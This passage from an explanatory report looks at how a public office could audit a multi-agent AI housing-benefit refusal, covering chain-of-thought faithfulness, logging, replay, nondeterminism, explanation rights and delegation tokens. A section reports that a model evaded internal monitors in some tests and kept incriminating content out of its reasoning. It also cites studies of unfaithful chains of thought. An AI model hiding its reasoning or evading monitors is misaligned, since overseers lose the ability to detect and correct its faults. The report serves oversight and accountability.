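He also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. Its text mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a chain of thought could be useful for detecting misconduct but a poor guide to ordinary influences, such as those behind the error in the housing case.

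*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* avoids planted hints, which are arguably artificial, and instead looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, with a different justification each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others on such tests, but were still not entirely faithful.

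### GPT-6 Astra and less readable reasoning

A more capable model may leave a less informative record. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer can detect a problem by reading the chain of thought. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety documentation as describing "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra evaded OpenAI's internal monitors.

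OpenAI obtained these results mainly by instructing the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggested that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Nobody instructs a housing agent to hide its reasons, so an appeal body cannot use the results to estimate how often such an agent's explanation would be wrong. But OpenAI had no commercial interest in exaggerating this weakness, and it concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

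Astra uses "looped" Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all, though they said it did not necessarily make Astra itself harder to monitor.

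### Keeping the text without treating it as testimony

An incomplete chain of thought can still be worth keeping. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought need not mirror the internal computation perfectly, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour an observer is looking for. If agent A's text contained the words "payroll returned 1,900 for January", the appeal body could compare them with agent B's reply and establish that agent A had received the month along with the figure. That would narrow the search for the fault, whether or not the rest of the text was faithful.

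An office that keeps only the final answer loses much of this information. In a keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He infers that models suppress the information, but a keyword count cannot establish that, since a short answer may just leave out detail. In either case, an office that deletes the chain of thought may be deleting the only mention of what influenced the result. Some suppliers show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, so the office should find out what it can obtain before it signs a contract.

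An appeal body should treat a chain of thought as a source of leads rather than as a witness statement. If the text mentions a January figure, for example, the body can look for the January query. Witness statements have safeguards that a chain of thought lacks: a witness remembers the event, answers questions about it and may face a penalty for lying. The fluency of a chain of thought can also make a weak explanation persuasive.

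The record should also include when the model produced each explanation. A chain of thought comes before the recommendation and may have influenced it. An explanation that the office requests after the applicant complains cannot have influenced the refusal, and in month eight it would come from a different model.

### Testing a reason by changing the facts

The planted hints worked as a test because the researchers changed one thing and watched the answer. An investigator can apply the same method to a stated reason. If agent A's recommendation rested on income, then changing the income and nothing else should change the recommendation. Models can give different outputs for the same input, so the investigator should run each version several times and compare how often it leads to a refusal:

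effect of the change = share of refusals with the original file − share of refusals with the changed file

The test might produce these results for the housing case, with 20 runs of each version. The income that should have counted was February's, €1,450.

| Figure given to agent A | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| €1,900, with no month (the original file) | 20 |
| €1,450, with no month | 1 |
| €1,590, just under the limit | 2 |
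| €1,900, clearly marked "January" | 19 |

The effect of using February's income is 20/20 − 1/20, or 95 percentage points, which strongly supports agent A's stated reason. The result just under the limit suggests that agent A was applying the limit and not just reacting to a high income. The last row suggests that agent A seldom objects when it receives a figure for the wrong month, a weakness that the explanation did not mention. To find out why agent B looked up January, the investigator still needs agent B's query and instructions.

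If the file with €1,450 had still produced 18 refusals, the investigator would have to look for another cause, perhaps the earlier caseworker's note. It also makes sense to vary details that the explanation does not mention, such as the applicant's name or neighbourhood, because they may have influenced the decision without being recorded.

A reason can fail this test and still be genuine. If the applicant earned too much and also lived outside the office's area, correcting the income alone would not change the outcome, so the investigator would have to change each factor separately and then both together. The changes must also be consistent. If the investigator alters the payroll figure but leaves the old income on the application form, agent A may react to the contradiction instead of the income.

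A different test changes the chain of thought itself. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted errors and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In such cases the answer probably did not depend on the written steps. The paper also cites a caution from Parcalabescu and Frank that tests of faithfulness may measure whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than how it works inside. This distinction matters a good deal to researchers but less to the applicant, who mainly wants to know whether the correct income would have changed the result.

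All these tests require the original model and the exact input it received, which the office may no longer have in month eight. The office could instead run the income test when agent A first recommends a refusal, and store the results. Running each version 20 times would multiply the computing needed, so an office might test only a sample of refusals, or use fewer runs and accept a less certain answer.

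### Legal rights to an explanation

If the housing office were in the European Union, two laws could entitle the applicant to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most kinds of high-risk AI system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act lists assessing eligibility for essential public benefits as a high-risk use, so a housing benefit would probably qualify. But Article 86 could not apply before August 2026, which is too late for a refusal in March.

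The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so the office could not simply refer the applicant to its supplier. The office would need to know what the caseworker contributed before it could describe the AI's role honestly. The statement "The AI recommended refusal and a caseworker approved it" is accurate, but it does not show whether the caseworker checked the recommendation carefully or only clicked to approve it.

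The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

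This GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so the record of the caseworker's review could decide whether it applies. Evidence of a real review would help the office argue that the right does not apply, while an approval after 40 seconds, with the payroll reply unopened, would weaken that argument. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already ruled that a score can be an automated decision if its recipient relies heavily on it. Article 86, by contrast, does not require the decision to be fully automated.

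The Court insists on an explanation of the procedure actually used, so it is risky for an office to paste a model's explanation into its reply, since that explanation may describe a different procedure. But the Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The income test gives this kind of answer: "With a monthly income of €1,450, the system would almost always have recommended approval." The applicant, who earned €1,450 in February, could see at once that the office had used the wrong figure.

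## Recording the state of the system

To run the income test in month eight, an investigator needs the system state from March, meaning everything that could have changed agent A's output.

### What can change an output

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a single call to a language model as a function:

*y* = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*)

Here *y* is the output and *x* is the prompt, all the text that the model receives. The seed *s* is a number that fixes any random choices. *M* is the model's code and its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. *D* is the deployment, which includes the serving software and the processors, and *T* is a set of performance settings. *B* is the batch, the other requests that the server processes at the same time, which can affect a housing decision even though they should not.

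Most of what the office controls is in *x*. Before agent A's model generates any output, the software combines the standing instructions, the application, notes from memory, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier tool calls into one text. Saving that text exactly as sent captures all of them, but the office also has to label where each part came from.

| Part of the state | What to keep | Reason |
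|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version number, and a hash if the office has the files | The files are too large to copy for each run |
| Standing instructions | Version number, with every version's text in an archive | The wording changes often, but many runs share it |
| User input | Copy | The applicant may not have another |
| Retrieved documents | Copy of the passages the model received | The source may change or disappear |
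| Memory | Copy of the notes the agent read | The agent may overwrite them |
| Tool definitions | Version number, with the text in an archive | The model relies on them to choose a tool and fill in the request |
| Tool results | Copy | The payroll entry may change |
| Sampling settings | The values the software actually sent | They take up a few bytes |
| Filters | Version number, and anything the filter blocked or altered | A blocked reply can look like an empty one |
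| Serving software and hardware | Version numbers and type of processor | They affect how the computer rounds numbers |

A hash is not enough for anything an investigator may need to read. Suppose the office kept only a hash of the payroll reply, and the employer later corrected January's entry. The investigator could confirm that today's entry differs from what agent B received, but could not recover the €1,900 figure from the hash. Similarly, a version number is useful only while somebody keeps the version it refers to.

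Records of settings can also be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of AI agents on invented financial tasks. The logs for Anthropic's models gave a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. But the software had never sent a temperature to Anthropic, so the models ran at the provider's default.

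The same software had a second flaw. It extracted each decision from the model's text, and when it could not find one, it entered the last option on its list, "investigate" for one task and "quarantine" for the other. Nothing in the logs distinguishes these defaults from real decisions. In a housing office, a similar default could turn an unreadable answer into a refusal that the model had not recommended. The office should therefore keep the model's raw text and the version of the program that interpreted it.

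### Snapshots and event logs

A snapshot is a copy of the whole state at one moment. An event log records each change to the state, and an investigator rebuilds the state by starting from a known point and applying the changes in order. Snapshots are quick to read, but they take up more space and leave out whatever happened between them. Many systems take occasional snapshots and log the events since the last one.

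Here is what a snapshot of agent A might contain at the moment it recommended refusal:

```
20 March 2026, 10:02:21
instructions:    version 7
applicant:       4471
monthly_income:  1900
income_limit:    1600
recommendation:  refuse
```

An event log of the same application might look like this:

```
10:02:11  agent A requests from agent B: monthly income, applicant 4471
10:02:14  agent B queries payroll: applicant 4471, month 2026-01
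10:02:15  payroll returns: 1900, month 2026-01
10:02:17  agent B returns: monthly income 1900
10:02:21  agent A recommends refusal
10:09:40  caseworker opens the recommendation
10:10:20  caseworker approves it
```

Only the event log shows that agent B read the wrong month. Agent B chose January and then left the month out of its reply, so agent A could not detect the error. The log also rules out the other explanations. Agent A's request named no month, the payroll database returned the month that agent B had asked for, and agent A read the figure correctly.

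The result depends on what the office saved and when. A snapshot of agent B at 10:02:15 would also have contained January, while a log that omitted the month would have been no better than the snapshot of agent A. Neither record shows why agent B chose January. The employer may have filed February's income late, and to check this, the investigator needs to know what the payroll database contained on 20 March. Copying the whole database for every query would be impractical, but if the database keeps old entries with their filing dates, the investigator can look this up later.

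Rebuilding a state from events also works only if the log is complete. If the software did not record a correction to the applicant's file, the investigator would reconstruct a plausible state that never existed. A hash chain can reveal that an entry was deleted, but not that the software failed to write one.

Recording the events need not slow the agents down much. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. It added a median of 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage per step. At that rate, the seven entries above would take about 10 kilobytes, and 100,000 applications about a gigabyte. A real office would need more, since the test cases were short and a housing file may include long documents. The software also removes secrets before it stores anything, so an office using this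 feature would have to make sure that it did not remove the income figure as personal data.

### What vehicle recorders keep

Cars have had both kinds of record for some time. An event data recorder stores measurements from the seconds around a crash. It typically overwrites its memory continuously until a sudden change in speed or an airbag deployment triggers it to save the data. American rules have required these recorders to keep the car's speed, accelerator position and brake use for the five seconds before the crash. An amendment of December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds.

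An event data recorder can show that a car did not brake, but if the car was steering itself, an investigator also has to know whether the driver or the system was responsible for braking. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane without constant supervision by the driver, therefore requires a second device, the data storage system for automated driving. It records when the automated system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry includes the time, some include a reason, and the software version in use at that moment must be identifiable. The device also records when the event data recorder is triggered, which helps investigators and courts read the two records together.

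The housing office could usefully copy one feature of the UN device, which records a short list of events that a regulator chose in advance because they determine who was in control. The office would record the version of each agent and the times when agent A finished, the caseworker opened the file and the caseworker approved. This record would show the 40 seconds but not the wrong month. The UN device has a similar limit, since it records a handover but not what the car's cameras detected.

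The crash trigger would be much less useful to the office. A car can detect an impact, but nothing unusual happens inside a computer when an agent recommends the wrong refusal. A recorder that overwrote its memory would have lost the evidence by the time the applicant appealed. The office could instead treat every refusal as the trigger and keep the full state for each one.

### Records of how the system was built

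Suppose another office discovers that a certain model version often confuses months. The housing office would want to know whether it had used the same version, perhaps inside a product with a different name. It could answer this sort of question with a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a piece of software. Several projects have extended the idea to AI.

SPDX and CycloneDX are two widely used formats for such lists. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum that a list for an AI system should contain, whatever the format. Model signing makes it possible to check whether model files are the ones their publisher released. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed file containing a hash of every file in the model. Build provenance records how the files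 were produced. AIBoMGen, for example, creates a signed list while the model is training.

| Record | What it identifies | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX | Software components and, in optional sections, models, datasets and how someone built the software | Possibly everything about AI, since only the core section is mandatory |
| CycloneDX | The model's name, version, licence and links, plus training data and known limitations if someone filled them in | Whatever the publisher never documented |
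| G7 minimum elements | Model version and hash, producer, datasets, data flows, infrastructure and security measures | The system's level of autonomy, which the group discussed but left out |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Who signed the files, and whether they have changed since | Training data and hardware, which were still planned additions in June 2025 |
| AIBoMGen | The datasets, training environment and resulting files | The office's own instructions, tools and inputs |

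An SPDX file can comply with the format and still be of little use for an AI audit, because the sections that SPDX calls profiles are optional. The AI profile has fields for the model's type, limitations, training and much else, but a supplier can leave the whole profile out. The G7 elements are also voluntary, and they allow whoever compiles a list to mark a hash as "unknown" if they don't have access to the file, as would usually be the case for an office that rents a model over the internet.

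In practice these lists are often incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate CycloneDX lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. That score overstates how well the lists describe the models, because each list earned 20 points for required fields, such as the format version, that mainly describe the list itself. The part on training data, limitations and similar matters was about 20% complete on average, and only 39% of lists named a dataset. The tool could use only public information, so some publishers may know more than they disclose. The score counts a field as complete if it has content, even if the content is false.

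Even a complete and signed list would not prove which model was used for a decision. The signature shows that the files on the supplier's disk are genuine, but the server might have loaded other files on 20 March. Sharif claims, in a draft standard with no official backing, that no system in production signs each output to tie it to a particular model version. The office can at least log the version that the server reports with every reply, but for a rented model it has to trust the provider's report.

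### Replaying the decision

Replay means running a recorded step again from the saved state to see whether it gives the same result. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives saved or otherwise fixed results. In the housing case, the two methods could lead to opposite decisions. If agent B's instructions asked for the "most recent monthly income", a live rerun in October might fetch September's figure, and the agents might approve the application. A controlled replay would use the saved figure of €1,900, so an investigator could check whether agent A still recommends refusal on the evidence it had in March.

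A controlled replay has no saved reply to return if the agent makes a new request, such as agent B asking for February instead of January. Khatchadourian therefore wants an explicit rule for unmatched calls. The safest rule is to stop and report the mismatch. Chronicle finds each saved reply by the name of the step and the number of times the agent has reached it, and raises an error if that number changes. As Chawla and Koul describe it, this check would not catch a changed month, so a request for February could receive January's figure.

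Chronicle can also replay a run without using a model. In a full replay, it returns the recorded output for every model and tool call and reruns only the ordinary program code between them. This could expose a program that had turned an unreadable answer into a refusal, but it could not test whether agent A's reason was genuine, because agent A's model would not run.

Developers can also replay part of a run and execute the rest again. Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded mistakes. In one, a tool read a request to sell about $1,000 of shares as a request to sell 1,000 shares, and sold about $190,000 worth. For each mistake, they replayed the recorded model output that led up to it, then ran the faulty tool and a corrected one. Every faulty tool failed the test and every corrected one passed. A housing office could use the same method to check that a new rule would have stopped the January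 query, but this would test the rule on only one application. When Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, no test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of them, mostly because each recording contained a single input.

Chawla and Koul replaced the language models with simple programs that always give the same answer. Their full replays matched in all 20 repetitions, which shows that the mechanism works but not that a real model would produce the same output each time. They also warn that a step can be replayed only if its output depends solely on its recorded input. A step that reads a clock or a database doesn't meet this condition, and "most recent monthly income" depends on both.

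Investigators must also decide what counts as the same result. In one set of Khatchadourian's runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case it chose "quarantine" every time but called the tool for alerting a person only on the first attempt. Even comparing the tools' names would not have exposed the error in the housing case, because payroll queries for January and February use the same tool, so investigators have to compare the details of each request.

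The number of repetitions also matters. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*, or 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. If an office replays a refusal three times and gets three refusals, the system may still give a different answer some of the time.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this problem, even though the model then always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of one). For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace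 as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab found that when a server running a language model receives exactly the same set of requests, it produces exactly the same results. The same individual request can still produce different results, because the server groups requests into batches to save time, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up each sum. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which no single user can control or see. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally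 probable, a tiny difference can change which word the model chooses, and every later word then depends on that choice. Engineers often attribute the variation to chips adding numbers in an unpredictable order because many calculations run at once, but the lab found that this doesn't happen when a model generates text.

The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In one part of the calculation, the server may divide 1,000 items into four groups of 250 when it is quiet and differently when it is busy. The researchers fixed the group size at 256, which always gives three full groups and one of 232. With changes like this throughout, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but the software ran more slowly. A separate test with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

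Common serving software soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a repeatable mode for the SGLang server that was 34% slower on average. The mode also accepts a seed with each request, so runs above temperature zero are repeatable too. vLLM, another popular server, has a similar mode. Its documentation, *Batch Invariance*, lists dozens of models that the developers have tested in this mode, but still describes the feature as a beta version. *Batch-invariance*, a December 2025 student report by Yang, In and Zhang, found that none of the small models it tested was repeatable with vLLM's first attempt. More recently, *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by the engineer monishver11, documented a failure on one type of older chip.

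The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server with larger models. Xin and colleagues measured the time per token on four processors and found that SGLang's repeatable mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as normal, and vLLM's 2.8 to 10.3 times. Their own method, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast calculations and fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch. These measurements come from Detent's developers, and its guarantee holds only while the performance settings, *T* in the formula, stay the same. An office that relied on Detent would have to record those settings too.

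Xin and colleagues also found that changing only the load on a standard SGLang server changed the model's answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). Server load might similarly change the decision on a housing application near the income limit, but probably not on one far above it. If a single replay in month eight produced an approval, the investigator could not tell whether that approval or the original refusal was unusual. Repeated runs, as in the income test, avoid this problem without special software. A repeatable server is more useful when someone has to prove that a particular text came from a particular model.

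### When a provider changes or retires the model

All of this assumes that the old model still runs. Providers often offer a model under a general name, which they periodically switch to a newer version, and under a dated name, which is supposed to stay with the same version. If the housing office requested the general name and logged only that, by October its record from March could refer to any of several models. A dated name is better but still incomplete, because the provider may update its filters, hidden instructions or serving software without changing the name.

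Eventually the provider retires the dated version as well, sometimes with only a few months' notice. Requests to it then fail or go to a successor. The investigator can run the saved input through the successor, but the result does not show why the old model refused. Even an approval would not show that the old model was faulty. The records of what happened remain useful even if no copy of the model exists. The event log from March, for example, would still show the January query. But the office can no longer run the income test or other experiments on the model's reasons.

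An office that runs an open-weight model itself can keep a copy. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an inexpensive disk. The office would also need the old serving software and suitable hardware, which both become harder to maintain over time. An office that rents a model depends on the provider to keep it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this does not give customers a right to use them. An office could ask for such access in its contract, at least for as long as people can appeal.

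Otherwise the office has to run the income test before the switch in month three, at least on a sample of recent refusals. The sample might not include the applicant who appeals, but it could still show, five months before the appeal, that agent A handles wrong months poorly.

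## Tracing delegated authority

The event log from March shows that agent A asked agent B for the applicant's income and that agent B then queried the payroll database. It does not show who authorized them. To find out, an investigator has to follow the delegation chain, the sequence in which authority passed from the housing office to the caseworker and on to the two agents. The first part of that chain is between people, and public bodies recorded such delegations long before they used AI.

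### Registers of who may decide what

A law usually gives a power to the head of a public body, who cannot decide every case in person. The head delegates the power in writing to the holders of certain posts, often up to a limit, and the body lists these delegations in a register. A useful entry includes the power, the law behind it, the post, any limit, and the delegation's start and end dates. The appeal body needs the entry that applied on 20 March, so the office must keep old entries when posts or limits change.

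Even with clear delegations, it can be hard to tell whether an official has used a power. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, a man who owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation had delegated the power to do this to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer had authority to use it in the Deputy's name. The officer could legally have cancelled all the interest himself, but he thought a more senior colleague had to approve anything above $75,000.

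The tax officer meant only to agree a date for Pintarich to pay his tax while the office considered whether to cancel the interest. The officer typed some details into a template system, which produced a letter and sent it before he had read it. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 and described this sum as including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office refused to cancel most of the interest, and Pintarich argued that the letter had already cancelled it.

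Two of the three judges ruled against him. They held that a decision generally requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that makes the conclusion final. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair and expected such mix-ups to be rare. Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practice and whether people outside the agency would take the letter for a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what an officer had been thinking. Campbell (2018) reported in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

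The court could reconstruct the officer's thinking better than the software's contribution. The officer could not remember his conversation with Pintarich, but a note he had made a few days before the letter showed that the office was still considering the interest. Nobody produced evidence of which template he had chosen, and he could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter.

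In the housing case, the majority's test would make the record of the caseworker's review more important. If the file contains only "Agree" after 40 seconds, someone could argue that the caseworker never reached a conclusion and that no decision exists. This argument could help an applicant who wants a refusal set aside, or an office that wants to escape an approval it sent by mistake. It might fail, because the majority presented its test as a general description that may not fit every issue. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the court case, argues for a more flexible and modern reading of "decision".

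Parliament can avoid the problem by stating in a law that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 does this. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, requires new laws to give express authority wherever a system itself makes a decision under legislation. An agency without such a law should not list agent A in its register as if the agent held a post.

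Australia still has no general law on automated decision-making by government. In 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, called for a consistent legal framework, and the Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on it with *Use of automated decision-making by government*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead the work. In September, Kate Chaney MP introduced a separate bill, which her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, including the power to override them. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reported that in early November the House of Representatives was still considering her bill and the government had given no date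 for its own draft.

The same report describes a tool that set the level of home care for older Australians. The tool often underestimated what people needed, but assessors were not allowed to correct its results. A register for such a system could still name the assessor as the decision-maker, so registers should record whether the named official can reject the software's result.

### Impersonation and delegation

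The easiest way to give an agent access to a database is to let it use somebody's login. If agent B used the caseworker's login, the payroll database would record that the caseworker had made the query. Security engineers call this impersonation, because the agent has the person's rights and other systems cannot distinguish between them. With delegation, the agent has its own identity, and the record names both the agent and the person.

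```
impersonation:  caseworker 17 read payroll, applicant 4471
delegation:     agent B read payroll, applicant 4471,
                on behalf of caseworker 17
```

The IETF's standard for passing authority between services, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, 2020), supports both methods. It works with tokens, small pieces of data that software presents to gain access, much as a visitor shows a pass. In the housing case, delegation could work like this:

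1. The caseworker logs in, and the office's authorisation server issues a token that names the caseworker.
2. Agent A sends the server this token and one that identifies agent A. The server returns a new token, which names the caseworker as the subject and agent A as the actor.
3. Agent A passes the new token to agent B with its request. Agent B exchanges it in the same way for a token that the payroll database will accept.
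4. The database checks the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time, and then answers the query.

The token that reaches the database might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "housing-office-login",
  "aud": "payroll-database",
  "jti": "token-883",
  "exp": 1774001100,
  "scope": "payroll.read",
  "sub": "caseworker-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-a"
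    }
  }
}
```

The number after "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:05 on 20 March 2026. The outer "act" entry names the current actor, and the entry nested inside it names the previous one. Authority therefore passed from caseworker 17 to agent A and then to agent B, although agent B comes first in the token.

Under the standard, the database considers only the current actor and the token's main fields when deciding whether to grant access. Earlier actors are listed for information only, so the inner entry is mainly useful to auditors. It would show an appeal body that agent A came before agent B, but not what agent A requested, when it did so, or what limits agent A's token contained. For those details, the appeal body needs the server's log of each exchange. The office should also keep the tokens, but only once they have expired, because anyone who copied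 a live token from the log might be able to use it.

The authorisation server can issue the token in a signed format that lets the payroll database read and check this chain. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an identity standards organisation, is therefore too sweeping when it objects that only the server can read the chain and that nothing protects it from tampering. But the server's signature is usually the only one, so an attacker who controlled the server could sign a chain that had never existed, and agents A and B would have signed nothing that could contradict it.

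### How authority should shrink

Each holder in a chain should be able to pass on all or part of its authority, but never more than it has. Engineers call this narrowing attenuation. In the housing case it could look like this:

| Holder | What it may do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker 17 | Read the files and income data of all assigned applicants | The delegation in the register ends |
| Agent A | Read the file and income data of applicant 4471 | 20 March, 17:00 |
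| Agent B | Read the February income of applicant 4471 | 20 March, 10:05 |

If *P* is the set of permitted actions and *t* the expiry time, the rule for the caseworker (*C*) and the two agents is

*P*<sub>B</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>A</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>C</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>C</sub>

where ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". A query for January would be within agent A's permissions but outside agent B's, so the database would refuse it. Token exchange allows the server to narrow a token in this way but does not force it to.

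The rule is harder to apply when an agent also has permissions of its own. Agent B had access to the payroll database before agent A contacted it. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asks whether an agent given a task should use the delegating agent's authority, its own, or neither. Bucci and colleagues allow a delegate to combine the permissions it receives with those it already holds. Under that rule, agent B could read January's income with its own access, even if the token for this task covered only February. A program with broad access can also use it on behalf of someone who has no right to the data, which engineers call the confused deputy problem. The office could prevent this by removing agent B's general access and requiring a token from the caller for every query. If it keeps the general access, the log has to record which permission agent B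 used.

Authority must also end when the office withdraws it, but a database that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires. The number of unauthorised actions possible after a withdrawal is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the time left on the token. At five queries a second, an agent with five minutes left could make 1,500. Tallam describes work by Parakhin that limits the number of actions instead of the time. If the agent has to renew its permission after every 20 queries, it can make at most 20 after the withdrawal, however fast it works. But an agent that made one query a week could continue for months under this limit, so the token needs an expiry time as well.

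Even a database that checks the current status before every query can run a query after the permission has been withdrawn, if word of the withdrawal has not yet reached it. The log should therefore record both when the office withdrew the permission and when the database received that information. An investigator could then tell an unavoidable delay of a second from a database's failure to check all day.

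### Tokens made for agents and single tasks

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used login system, with tokens for agents. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and records the limits of what the user has authorised. An investigator could then check the user, the agent and the permission separately, which is not possible with a shared login.

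Capability tokens contain the permission itself. With UCAN and ZCAP, two such designs, a holder can make a narrower version, sign it and pass it on. The recipient can check every signature in the chain, and no step can add authority. Bucci and colleagues favour these designs partly because the agent signs its request together with the delegation. They describe an earlier system that signed the two separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to valid permissions. In the housing case, separate signatures could leave the office with a genuine permission for February and a genuine request for January, but no proof that agent B had used one for the other.

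Checking such tokens can be quick. Prakash has designed one format for a single step and another for longer chains. Tallam reports that verifying the single-step format takes 0.049 milliseconds, and that the design rejected all 600 attacks in a test. The test is weak evidence of how the design would handle attacks that the testers had not thought of.

The IETF's OAuth working group has developed transaction tokens for a narrower purpose. When a request enters an organisation's systems, a central service issues a short-lived token containing an identifier and the details of that transaction. Internal services pass the token along and cannot change those details. If the details included applicant 4471 and February, the payroll database could detect any attempt by agent B to replace the month.

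| Design | Who vouches for the authority | Main benefit for an investigator | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The authorisation server | Names the subject and successive actors | Does not force permissions to narrow |
| South and colleagues | The signer of the delegation token | Separates user, agent and permission | Does not show whether the user still wants the task done |
| Capability tokens | Each holder that passes authority on | Allows others to check every step | Does not show whether the task has ended |
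| Transaction tokens | A central service | Ties internal calls to one transaction | Works within one trust domain, usually one organisation |

An office could use both kinds of token, for instance transaction tokens internally and capability tokens with suppliers. This would add another point where tracing could fail, because someone would have to record which internal transaction led to which external permission.

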